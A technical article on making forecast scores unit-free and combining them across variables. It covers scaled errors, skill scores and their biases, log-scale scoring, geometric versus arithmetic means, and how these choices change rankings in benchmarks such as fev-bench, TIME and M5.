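
The denominator can also be zero if the variable never changed in the past. Zhao and colleagues replace any standard deviation below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰. This prevents division by zero, but a CRPS of 0.01 divided by 10⁻¹⁰ is 100 million, and one such dataset would dominate any average.

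Trends cause a less obvious problem by inflating the standard deviation used as the denominator. Suppose a variable rises by 10 units a year, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of its values is about 58 over 20 years and 115 over 40 years, because the trend spreads the values further apart as the record gets longer. A forecaster who ignores the trend and repeats last year's value is about 10 units off each year. Dividing by the 20-year standard deviation gives a scaled error of 0.17, which looks much better than the lake's 0.56, even though extending a straight line through the past values would give a smaller error.

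Raw and scaled errors are easy to mix up, as in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. They write that they compute the RMSE on series rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. But their table of results by dataset gives the model Chronos-2 an RMSE of 484 for the Bitcoin price and 0.318 for the water level at San Francisco, which look like dollars and metres. Short samples of the two variables in the same paper have standard deviations of 1,458 dollars and 0.558 m. Dividing by these gives roughly 0.33 for Bitcoin and 0.57 for the water level, so the water level now has the larger error. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the models on each dataset.

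### The past error of a naive forecast

In 2006 the forecasting researchers Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed dividing by the average error that a naive forecast made in the past. The naive forecast repeats the previous value. For a forecast $x$ of the outcome $y$, after $n$ past observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the scaled error is

$$\frac{|x - y|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} |y_i - y_{i-1}|}$$

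The average over many cases is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). A value below 1 means the method's errors were smaller than the naive forecast's typical past error. Researchers can divide the CRPS by the same past error. For seasonal data, they often use the value from one season earlier as the naive forecast. Six of the eleven earlier benchmarks that Wen and colleagues list use MASE.

With a steady trend, this denominator does not grow as the record gets longer. In the example above, the naive forecast's past error is about 10 units whether the record covers 20 or 40 years. The forecaster who repeats last year's value now scores about 1, and one who follows the trend scores well below 0.1.

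This scaling works less well when a series grows by a fixed percentage. One series used by Wen and colleagues is China's gross domestic product, with 64 annual values that range from 47 billion to 18.7 trillion dollars. If it had grown at a constant rate, that rate would be about 10% a year. The average past rise would be 0.3 trillion dollars, but the next one would be 1.9 trillion. The naive forecast would then have a scaled error of more than 6, even though the scale is its own average past error.

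The scaled score also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. For the city's temperature, the best possible seven-day forecast has an expected CRPS of 2.76 °C. Dividing this by the naive one-day forecast's average error of 2.52 °C gives a scaled score of 1.09. The best possible forecast looks worse than the naive one because predicting one day ahead is easier than predicting seven. A naive seven-day forecast, which repeats today's temperature, would have an average error of 5.02 °C.

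For variables that rarely change, the denominator can be very small. In the desert, where 10 mm of rain falls on one day in a hundred, the average change from one day to the next is about 0.2 mm. Forecasting no rain on a rainy day gives a scaled error of 50. In the wet region, where 10 mm falls on half of all days, the average change is 5 mm if the days are independent, and the same mistake gives a scaled error of 2. If the past record contains no rain, the denominator is zero.

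### The mean size of the observations

A third option is to divide the score by the average absolute value of the observations, as *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* does. This turns the score into something like a percentage.

CRPS divided by the mean is the same whether a price is in dollars or cents, but it depends on where a scale puts its zero. At the airport, where the mean temperature is 21 °C, the perfect forecaster's expected CRPS of 1.25 °C is 6.0% of the mean. In Fahrenheit it is 2.25 out of 69.8, or 3.2%, and in kelvin it is 1.25 out of 294.15, or 0.4%. Where the temperature stays within a fraction of a degree of 0 °C, the percentage can be very large.

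Even when a variable has a natural zero, its mean size is a poor guide to how much it changes. The table shows how a forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution would score on four series from Wen and colleagues. It treats each distribution as normal, with the sample mean and standard deviation they publish.

| Variable | Mean | Standard deviation | CRPS ÷ mean | CRPS ÷ standard deviation |
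|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price, each second (dollars) | 61,667 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.56 |
| Bitcoin price, each hour (dollars) | 65,330 | 1,458 | 1.3% | 0.56 |
| Flow of the Potomac (cubic feet per second) | 9,824 | 653 | 3.7% | 0.56 |
| Earthquakes worldwide, each hour | 10.7 | 4.1 | 21% | 0.56 |

All four forecasters use the same unskilled method, yet their percentage errors differ by a factor of more than 400. A small percentage error, such as 0.05% on the price of Bitcoin, is therefore not evidence of skill.

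### Skill scores

The most common denominator in meteorology is the score of a reference forecast on the same cases. The result is a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}}}$$

Higher skill is better. A skill of 1 is a perfect score, 0 means the method did no better than the reference, and negative values, which have no lower limit, mean it did worse. The usual references are chance, persistence (the latest observation) and climatology, according to a guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. The guide's reason for the comparison is that a forecast may be accurate only because the weather was easy to predict.

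A skill score can adjust for how hard the cases were, but dividing by a constant computed from past data can't. Suppose a method has a CRPS of 1 °C on calm days and 4 °C on stormy ones, while climatology has 2 °C and 8 °C. With 20 stormy days in 100, the method averages 1.6 °C, and with 40 it averages 2.2 °C. Its skill relative to climatology is 0.5 both times, because climatology's average also rises, from 3.2 °C to 4.4 °C.

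But the skill score is undefined when the reference forecast scores zero, because it divides by that score. This happens in a dry month in the desert if the reference forecast is "no rain".

### The same forecast, 0.80 and 0.55

Having no unit doesn't give skill scores a common meaning. The city's model, which removes 80% of the variance, has an expected MSE of 5 °C² against 25 °C² for climatology, so its skill is 0.80. Its expected CRPS is 1.26 °C against 2.82 °C, so its skill is 0.55. The CRPS of an ideal normal forecast is proportional to the standard deviation, not the variance, and removing a share $r$ of the variance therefore gives a skill of

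$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r}$$

To reach 0.80 by CRPS, a model would have to remove 96% of the variance. A report of "80% skill" for temperature and "55% skill" for pressure may describe two equally good forecasts if the scores differ. (The familiar $R^2$ is a skill score as well: it compares the MSE with that of a constant forecast equal to the mean of the observations.)

The choice of reference matters just as much. These are the skill scores of the best possible forecast for the city's temperature, against two references that people commonly use:

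| Days ahead | Reference | Skill by MSE | Skill by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climatology | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Persistence | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Climatology | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Persistence | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The forecaster is perfect in every row. Its skill relative to climatology falls nearly to zero within a week, but its skill relative to persistence grows, because persistence gets worse faster than the forecast does.

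Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to the number 1 at the top of the scale. A skill score shows what share of the possible improvement a method achieved, but "possible" there means predicting every outcome exactly. Nobody can do this for the weather, because measurements of its present state are inexact and small errors grow. He writes down a better version, in which the score of a perfect probabilistic forecast, $S_{\text{perfect}}$, takes the place of zero:

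$$\frac{\bar S_{\text{ref}} - \bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}} - S_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The city's model would get 1 under both MSE and CRPS, which seems right, but as Wheatcroft says, nobody knows $S_{\text{perfect}}$. Even the ordinary skill score fails for the log score of a continuous variable, because an exact prediction gets an infinitely good score.

### Skill scores are improper, but rank fairly

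Bolin and Wallin cite Murphy (1973) for the result that skill scores are in general improper even if the underlying score is proper. This happens because the reference's score depends on the outcome, as the river's flow did.

Suppose it rains on 25% of days in the long run, and the climatological forecast is always 25%. Its Brier score is 0.5625 on a wet day and 0.0625 on a dry one. Today a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 50%. If the organisers compute a skill score for each day, an error on a dry day is penalised nine times as heavily as the same error on a wet one, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 10%. The table shows the scores for one wet day and one dry day, the average mix implied by the forecaster's belief.

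| Report | Brier score, wet | Brier score, dry | Average of the two skill scores | Skill of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.22 | 0.20 |
| 10% (hedged) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.31 |

The last column averages the Brier scores over both days before dividing. The honest forecaster then has the best score, as under the plain Brier score. When methods are compared on the same cases with the same reference, every average score is divided by the same positive number, so the skill score ranks the methods exactly as the average score does.

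Today's weather still affects the denominator, so some incentive to hedge remains, but that incentive shrinks as cases accumulate. If the reference's Brier scores on 99 other days add up to 18.6, a forecaster who believes 50% does best to report about 49.3% today. It is better to average the scores first and divide afterwards, because averaging many skill scores, each from a handful of cases, can favour a dishonest method.

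### The bias of a ratio

Skill scores from small samples are also biased. Wheatcroft shows this with two equally good methods. On each of $N$ occasions, both draw their forecast from a normal distribution centred on the outcome, with a variance of 1. Their expected MSEs are equal, so the skill of one against the other should be 0. But the ratio of their two MSEs follows an F distribution, whose mean is $N/(N-2)$, and the expected skill is

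$$1 - \frac{N}{N-2}$$

The expected skill is −0.25 for 10 cases, −0.07 for 30 and −0.02 for 100. Using the other method as the reference also gives a negative expected skill, so each method appears worse than the other. The ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so samples in which the reference scores well by chance push its average above 1.

Real methods tend to miss in the same direction on the same days, which keeps the ratio of their scores closer to 1 than in the example and should make the bias smaller. Wheatcroft still finds that skill scores based on the Brier and log scores are also biased, and recommends the difference between the two average scores, which is unbiased. This only helps when comparing methods on a single variable, because a difference in MSE or CRPS has units again.

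Wen and colleagues use a form that avoids the problem in Wheatcroft's example, though they give a different reason for it, namely that it stays stable when errors are small. They compare each method's MSE with that of a seasonal naive forecast:

$$100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{naive}} - \mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{naive}} + \mathrm{MSE}}$$

The value lies between −100 and 100. Swapping the two methods changes only the sign, so two equally good methods average 0. The city's model would score 67 against climatology on this scale, a third number for the same forecast after 0.80 and 0.55.

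### Pooling places with different climates

Forecasters often compute one skill score for a whole continent. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show that such a score can indicate skill when the forecasts have none. They imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasting is impossible, so the best forecast is each island's own climatology. Temperatures are normally distributed with mean $\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. They simulate 40,000 days for each island and score forecasts of whether the temperature will be above zero.

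Skill should be 0 for every $\alpha$, but it rose as the islands moved apart. The usual calculation pools the days of both islands and uses one climatology for all of them, which gives a 50% chance of a temperature above zero. A forecaster who merely knows which island they are on beats that easily. The same thing happens with MSE and CRPS, as one can work out from the same set-up:

| $\alpha$ | Pooled Brier skill | Pooled MSE skill | Pooled CRPS skill |
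|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

At $\alpha = 2$, forecasters with no ability to predict the weather get the same MSE skill as the city's good model, and almost the same CRPS skill. Pooling summer with winter has the same effect if the reference is a single distribution for the whole year.

The inflation also hides differences between methods. Hamill and Juras point out that when the climates are far apart, every method looks nearly perfect, and the gap in scores between a good method and a mediocre one shrinks.

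Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately. To get a single number, one can either compute the reference's score with each region's own climatology and then pool the scores, or compute a skill score for each region and average those. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a forecaster has a rain skill of 0 in the wet region, where the reference's Brier score is 0.25, and a skill of 1 in the desert, where it is 0.0099. With equal numbers of days, pooling gives a skill of 0.04, because nearly all of the reference's error is in the wet region, and averaging gives 0.50. They suggest that 0.50 may fit a forecaster's intuition better. But averaging gives a lot of influence to a desert where it rarely rains, and with few cases in each region it brings back the incentive to hedge.

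### ClimateBench and a reference made of rivals

In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) choose a reference for climate models, which nobody expects to predict the weather in a given year. They score each model on the climate since 2015 with the fair CRPS and divide by the median score of the models in CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations. A model with a skill of 0 is therefore as good as the typical current model. When they score a CMIP6 model, they leave it out of the median, which slightly widens the gaps between CMIP6 models but can't change their order.

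They rejected a reference that pools all the models' simulations into one ensemble. The models disagree so much that the pooled ensemble would be far too wide, and almost any model centred on the observations would score better.

For global mean temperature, the skill of the CMIP6 models ranges from −2.6 to 0.7. A forecast of no warming, which repeats the average climate of 1985–2014, has a skill between −1.8 and −1.5 on the surface temperature series, so at least one model did worse. Three of the models warmed too fast. If climatology were the reference instead, the median model's skill would rise from 0 to about 0.6.

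For global precipitation, the typical skill is only 0.09 above or below zero. Observed rainfall varies more from year to year than the models' ensembles do, and it separates good models from bad ones only weakly, so the small values don't mean that the models are poor at rainfall and good at temperature. For the energy flowing in and out at the top of the atmosphere, the reference itself is poor. Satellites measured a growing energy imbalance for the Earth from 2015 to 2024, and every model predicted only about half of the increase, so a skill of 0 means that a model is as wrong as the others.

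Watson-Parris and colleagues publish a separate skill score for each variable and decline to combine them into an overall rank, although their example chart sorts the models by average skill. They compute confidence intervals by resampling and treat differences smaller than those intervals as ties. This is wise because each score rests on 8 to 11 yearly values.

### Experts and their questions

The variable can matter more than the forecaster even when scale plays no role. In the ice-sheet study that Nane and Cooke analysed, the percentile of the forecast at which the truth fell depended far more on the question than on the expert. That study is one of 49 in their data, which contain 6,761 forecasts of 580 variables, each giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. They repeated the analysis for the 23 studies with at least ten experts and ten variables, and concluded that the percentile generally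 varies more between variables than between experts.

Two experts on different panels, each with an average over ten questions, are therefore hard to compare even in percentiles.

Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, also built a version of the CRPS from these percentiles. If the truth falls at the fraction $v$ of the expert's distribution, the score is

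$$\frac13 - v + v^2$$

This score ranges from 1/12, when the true value is at the expert's median, to 1/3, when it is at either end of the expert's distribution. It has no unit and needs no reference forecast. An expert who states the right distribution has an expected score of 1/6, or about 0.167.

The score can miss a constant bias, which Nane and Cooke name as its drawback. An expert who always overestimates, so that the truth falls at the 20th percentile every time, scores 0.173, almost the same as the ideal expert. The score is also improper, because an expert who states ranges that are far too wide will find the truth near the middle each time and score close to 1/12, which is better than the ideal expert. Ranking experts by the lowest total would therefore favour those who state overly wide ranges. The score is useful as a test of calibration, and Nane and Cooke use it to check whether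 an expert's total is plausible for someone whose distributions are right.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Another way to lose the unit is to take logarithms of the forecast and the observation before scoring them. A change of unit multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels:

$$|\log(cx) - \log(cy)| = |\log x - \log y| = \left|\log \frac{x}{y}\right|$$

The CRPS measures relative errors when it is computed on the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. An error of 0.1 on the natural-log scale is about 10%. The score remains proper because the transformation is the same for every forecast, so reporting one's true distribution still gives the best expected score.

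*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse et al., 2023) argues for this kind of transformation in epidemic forecasting. The plain CRPS grows with the number of cases, so the average depends mostly on large places and on the peak of the epidemic. Others have defended this weighting, arguing that those places and weeks matter most to public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that it gives little weight to predicting an upswing while case numbers are still low.

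The transformation can change which method wins. Suppose there are 20 deaths in one week and 1,000 in a later one, and two methods each give single numbers:

| | Forecasts for the two weeks | Average absolute error | Average error on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 and 1,050 | 35 | 0.37 |
| Method B | 22 and 1,100 | 51 | 0.10 |

Method A is better on the ordinary scale because it was closer at the peak. Method B is better on the log scale because it was 10% too high both times, while A predicted twice the actual number of deaths in the early week. The order can change even in a single case. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 is closer than a forecast of 160 by difference, but 160 is closer by ratio. The scores on wind speed and on its cube disagreed for the same reason.

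The log scale also deals with the problem that growth causes for the naive denominator. If China's economic output rises by 10% a year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the naive forecast's past error on that scale is a fair guide to its next error.

However, logarithms overcorrect for small counts. In the two counties with 1,000 and 10 expected cases of a disease, the standard deviation due to chance is about 3% of the expected number in the big county and 32% in the small one. A perfect forecaster's CRPS is ten times as large in the big county on the ordinary scale, but about ten times as large in the small county on the log scale. Using MSE on the log scale also changes the best single-number forecast, which is no longer the mean. If 100 and 400 cases are equally likely, the mean is 250 but the best forecast on the log scale is 200.

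Zeros are the main practical obstacle, since zero has no logarithm. The usual fix is to add 1 to every value, but this makes the error depend on the unit again. A forecast of 20 cases when 10 occurred has an error of 0.65 after adding 1. If the same numbers are in thousands, as 0.020 and 0.010, the error is 0.01.

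## Combining several variables into one ranking

Many benchmarks test methods on dozens of variables and combine the scores into a single ranking. How they combine the scores can determine which method comes first.

Suppose two methods estimate the average weight and the average cholesterol of a group of patients. Method A is off by 4 kg and 10 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). Method B, the reference, is off by 2 kg and 20 mg/dL. The errors add up to 14 for A and 22 for B, a ratio of 0.64, so A looks 36% better. If weight is measured in grams instead, the sums are 4,010 and 2,020, a ratio of 1.99, so A looks about twice as bad.

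Dividing each error by the reference's error removes the units. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 2 for weight and 0.5 for cholesterol. Their mean is 1.25, so A seems 25% worse than B. But with A as the reference, B's ratios are 0.5 and 2, and B seems 25% worse than A. The arithmetic mean causes this because 2 is further from 1 than 0.5 is, although doubling and halving an error are opposite changes of the same size. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever one is the reference.

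| Way of combining | A relative to B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors, weight in kg | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Sum of errors, weight in g | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 1 | 1 |

### The case for the geometric mean

If a method has scores $A_1, \dots, A_n$ on $n$ variables and the reference has $R_1, \dots, R_n$, then

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_i}{R_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_i A_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i R_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

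The denominator on the right is the same for every method, so changing the reference multiplies all the results by the same number and does not change their order. Changing a unit has the same effect. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, cites Fleming and Wallace (1986) for this property.

Apart from the geometric mean, no ranking that uses only the errors and treats the variables alike stays the same when a variable's unit changes. Aczél and Roberts studied such merging rules in 1989. For two variables, treating them alike means that errors of $x$ and 1 are as good as errors of 1 and $x$. If the unit of the second variable changes so that its numbers grow by a factor $m$, the ranking must stay the same, so errors of $x$ and $m$ are as good as errors of 1 and $xm$. Any pair of errors is therefore as good as 1 paired with their product. The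 ranking can then depend only on the product, which gives the same order as the geometric mean.

Dividing each error by the variable's past standard deviation, which has the same unit, keeps the ranking from depending on units, but the ranking then depends on the divisors. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 kg and 40 mg/dL. A's scaled errors are then 0.5 and 0.25, B's are 0.25 and 0.5, and the two methods tie. If the weights had come from a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 16 kg, A would average 0.25 and B 0.31, so A would win.

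A single perfect score makes the geometric mean zero, however bad the other scores are. Shchur and colleagues therefore limit every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. With 100 variables, a perfect score on one of them then lowers the geometric mean by 4.5%, which is still a lot for one variable. If any ratio falls outside these limits, the choice of reference can again affect the ranking.

### Averaging before dividing

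*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models estimate statistics they are unlikely to have seen, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The benchmark has 178 statistics: 43 from job advertisements, 61 from data on private companies and 74 from a US health survey. For each one, a model gives a normal distribution, or a beta distribution if the statistic is a proportion. The models tested, including GPT-4 and o4-mini, have since been superseded.

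Renda and colleagues report an error ratio, the model's mean absolute error divided by that of a baseline. The baseline is an estimate from five random members of the group, such as five patients. As printed, their formula averages the model's errors over the variables before dividing. But the baseline formula covers a single variable, with no average, so it is unclear from the paper whether the team averaged before or after dividing.

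The order matters for the health survey, which mixes cholesterol, weight and other quantities. Suppose a model is off by 10 mg/dL, by 4 kg and by 0.30 on the share of people with some disease. The last error is very large, but eliminating it would only lower the average of the three numbers from 4.77 to 4.67. The job data are safer because the 43 statistics all seem to be average salaries for different groups of jobs.

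The benchmark also reports win rates, meaning how often the model came closer to the truth than the baseline. These don't depend on units or on the order of averaging. Against a baseline of five samples, o4-mini won on 39% of the job statistics, 60% of the company statistics and 70% of the health statistics. Yet Renda and colleagues found that most models' average errors were no better than the baseline's, and some were much worse. This can happen if the models are usually a little closer but occasionally far off. If the team averaged the errors before taking the ratio, a few statistics with large numbers could also have caused the mismatch between win rates and average errors. Computing the ratio for each statistic and then taking the geometric mean would rule out the second explanation.

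Units may affect the baseline too. It starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100,000, which is meant to carry almost no information. Suppose the average salary is 100,000 dollars, individual salaries have a standard deviation of 30,000, and the five people in the sample earn 100,000 on average. With salaries in thousands of dollars, the baseline's estimate is 99.8, or 99,800 dollars. With salaries in dollars, the starting distribution has a standard deviation of only 316 dollars around zero, and the estimate is about 56 dollars. One of the prompts includes an instruction to work in millions if the variable is in millions of dollars, so the benchmark probably avoids the problem. Models can also get units wrong. Renda and colleagues excluded the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B, because it misread the units and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

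### Two forecasting benchmarks

Benchmarks for forecasting models scale each variable's errors before combining them. The benchmark by Shchur and colleagues has 100 tasks, such as forecasting hourly energy demand or daily retail sales. Each task's score is a quantile loss at the nine deciles, divided by the past error of a seasonal naive forecast. The printed formula adds the nine losses instead of averaging them, so the score is about nine times a CRPS scaled in the same way. To combine the tasks, Shchur and colleagues divide each model's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios. If a model crashes on a task, it gets the naive forecast's score for that task.

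Another way to combine tasks is the average win rate, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. It ignores how large the differences are, and it changes when somebody adds a model. Adding models can even reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, and we then add two older versions of B that are slightly worse than B on every task but still better than A on the third. A now wins 6 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7 of 9, so B moves ahead although no forecast by A or B has changed.

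To see whether a lead is solid, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, and recompute the comparison between two models. They do this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. If this whole range is above 50% for model A's win rate against B, A's lead doesn't depend on a few tasks. But the intervals reflect the benchmark's mix of tasks. Of its 96 datasets, 26 are about energy and 5 about nature. Every task counts equally in the geometric mean, so a model that is good at forecasting energy demand has an advantage, and redrawing the tasks doesn't remove it.

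TIME, a benchmark by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), also takes the geometric mean of ratios to a seasonal naive forecast. It has 50 datasets and 98 tasks, where a task is a dataset paired with a forecast length. Datasets with frequent observations get three lengths and the others get one. These totals are consistent with 24 datasets providing 72 of the 98 tasks, in which case hourly or more frequent data count for much more than yearly data.

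Qiao and colleagues combined the results in two ways. For the overall ranking, they averaged the scores within each task, divided by the naive forecast's score, and then combined the tasks. In a more detailed analysis, they divided each series' score by the naive forecast's score before combining the series, so datasets with many series counted for more. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 mostly stayed in the top two under both methods, but models such as Toto changed places below them. Qiao and colleagues regard the right level of averaging as an open question. They also describe the CRPS as inherently scale-independent, but it is scale-independent only after it has been divided by a scale.

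### Short test sets

*Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ordinary mean of scaled scores and warns against geometric means, medians, ranks and win rates, because a proper score favours the honest forecast only on average and these other summaries don't estimate an average.

The effect is easy to see if each variable has a single case. Suppose that each of many share indexes will rise by 5% next month with a probability of 60% and will otherwise fall by 5%. One forecaster honestly reports 60% for every index, and another exaggerates and reports 90%. The CRPS is in percentage points:

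| Reported chance of a rise | CRPS if the index rises | CRPS if it falls | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

The exaggerating forecaster has a much better geometric mean and a win rate of 60% across the indexes. Adding more indexes doesn't correct this, but with 100 months for each index, the average scores would be close to 2.4 and 3.3 on every index, and all three summaries would rank the honest forecaster first.

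Corani and colleagues show the same thing with normal distributions. They draw 100,000 test sets of 4, 28 or 100 cases from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model uses this distribution as its estimate, and a misspecified model uses a standard deviation of 0.85. They score both on the CRPS and on the 90% and 99% quantiles. A mean rank below 1.5 means that the model scored better in more than half of the test sets. The last column is the geometric mean of the misspecified model's score divided by the true model's, so a value below 1 favours the misspecified model.

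| Score | Cases per test set | Mean rank, true model | Mean rank, misspecified model | Geometric mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 4 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 0.995 |
| CRPS | 28 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 1.005 |
| CRPS | 100 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.006 |
| 90% quantile | 4 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.988 |
| 90% quantile | 28 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.014 |
| 90% quantile | 100 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 1.018 |
| 99% quantile | 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.934 |
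| 99% quantile | 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.024 |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 1.061 |

The mean score favours the true model in all nine rows. The mean rank is wrong in three rows, all for quantiles, and the geometric mean is wrong in all three rows with four cases.

The 99% quantile shows why. It is 2.33 under the true model and 1.98 under the misspecified model. Nearly all observations fall below both values, and the lower quantile then has the smaller loss. An observation above the quantile is penalized 99 times as heavily per unit of distance as one below it, but such observations are rare. The chance that four observations in a row stay below 1.98 is 91%, and the misspecified model scores better on 91% of the test sets with four cases. The mean score includes the full size of the rare large losses, whereas a rank only records that the model did worse in those cases.

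The geometric mean's most awkward result is for the CRPS with four cases. Corani and colleagues write that the CRPS is better for the true distribution with any size of test set, but their own ratio of 0.995 contradicts this. The error is small and seems to arise because the geometric mean reflects percentage differences between scores. If an observation falls exactly at the mean, the misspecified model's CRPS is 15% lower than the true model's. If it falls three standard deviations away, the misspecified model's CRPS is only 3% higher, although the difference in points is larger. The median score also ranks the misspecified model first for both quantiles with four cases and for the 99% quantile with 28.

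### Sales in 30,490 series

Corani and colleagues then used real data from M5, a forecasting competition based on daily sales in Walmart stores. The data contain 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and most products sell only every few days. They compared the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, with the negative binomial distribution, which allows a larger variance and so gives more probability to sudden spikes. They scored both over the 28-day test period and over shorter parts of it.

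For the CRPS, the negative binomial had the best mean rank and the best mean scaled score, whatever the length of the test. For the 75% and 83.5% quantiles, the Poisson was best on both measures. For the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, the negative binomial always had the best mean scaled score, but the Poisson sometimes had the best mean rank. This happened for the 97.5% quantile on short tests but not long ones, and for the 99.5% quantile even with all 28 days. The pattern was the same in two smaller collections, with 3,000 and 5,000 monthly series.

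Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales. Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial is the right choice at the high quantiles because earlier research supports it and the mean rank moves towards it as the test gets longer. Their assumption is plausible, especially since their simulation predicts this movement.

They also compared three scaling factors, dividing the scores by the naive forecast's past error, by the average past sales, or by the past score of a forecast that repeats the distribution of all past sales. The same model had the best mean scaled score with all three. They conclude that the choice of scaling factor matters less than people had assumed, but still advise checking at least two.

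That conclusion fits the data it came from better than it fits a mix of weight, cholesterol and wages. All 30,490 series count products sold in shops, and the test compared only two models. For A and B, whose errors were in kilograms and mg/dL, the scaling factor determined which one ranked first.

The problem with geometric means in the simulation comes from having few cases for each ratio, so it doesn't rule them out. In the benchmark by Shchur and colleagues, each ratio compares average scores over a whole task. Small datasets have up to 20 test periods and large ones have thousands of series, so the averages should be fairly close to the expected scores. The detailed analysis by Qiao and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem because it computes a ratio for every series. A sensible compromise is to average the scores within each variable first, over as many cases as possible, and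 to use ratios only when combining variables.

### Easy and difficult variables

Corani and colleagues say that all the criteria lead to the same choice once the test sets are long enough. This holds in their simulation because the true model is better on every series. When each method is better on some variables, the criteria can disagree however long the test sets are.

Take the harbour, whose water level follows the tides, and the lake, whose level depends on unpredictable storms. Suppose we know the expected CRPS of two methods exactly and divide it by each variable's past standard deviation:

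| | Harbour | Lake | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Method B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

B has the better arithmetic mean and A has the better geometric mean. Each method is better on one variable, so they tie on rank. A's harbour forecast is twice as good as B's, but the scaled harbour scores are so small that this gains A only 0.04. B's lake forecast is only 12.5% better than A's but gains 0.08. The arithmetic mean therefore depends mainly on the variables that are hard to predict, while the geometric mean depends mainly on those where the methods differ by large percentages, often the predictable ones. A harbour master and a dam operator could reasonably prefer different rankings.

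A third approach needs neither a reference nor a scaling factor. If every method states a full distribution, one can average the log score, the Dawid–Sebastiani score or the scaled CRPS over the variables. A change of unit adds the same constant to every method's score, so the ranking stays the same, and the average remains proper. If a method states a variance equal to its actual MSE on each variable, its average Dawid–Sebastiani score on that variable is 1 plus the logarithm of its MSE. Averaging over the variables therefore ranks such methods exactly as the geometric mean of their MSEs does, which gives some support to using the geometric mean for methods that estimate their own accuracy correctly. However, these scores penalise over-confidence heavily, and they don't work for single-valued forecasts.

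None of these methods corrects for people answering different questions. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of studies, has a leaderboard that divides each prediction by a baseline standard deviation before averaging the errors. Users appear on it once they have made 10 numeric forecasts with known results in at least 5 studies. Two users can therefore have forecast entirely different studies, and the one with the lower average error may have had the easier ones.

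### One total or 1,887 customers

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, show how far a ranking can move when only the level of averaging changes. They forecast the monthly value of work on their company's marketplace, which connects businesses with repair technicians. The company's own method takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. For the total of all customers, this method ranked second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. For the 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

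The two rankings also differed in the methods included, the starting dates and the error measure. Islam and Mohammed checked whether these differences explain the reversal. With the same 19 methods and the same dates, the company's method was still second on the total but came 17th on individual customers. Scoring the total with the error measure used for customers moved the method from second to first. Weighting each customer by sales moved it only from 23rd to 20th of 25, so the reversal isn't mainly due to small customers counting as much as large ones.

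This is because the total is a different variable. In a typical month it moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. The ups and downs of thousands of customers largely cancel, leaving a smooth seasonal curve that almost any method can forecast. Islam and Mohammed also divided the customers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups by size and ranked the methods on the group totals. By mean rank, the company's method fell steadily from 5th of 19 on the overall total to 12th with 5 groups and 17th with 625.

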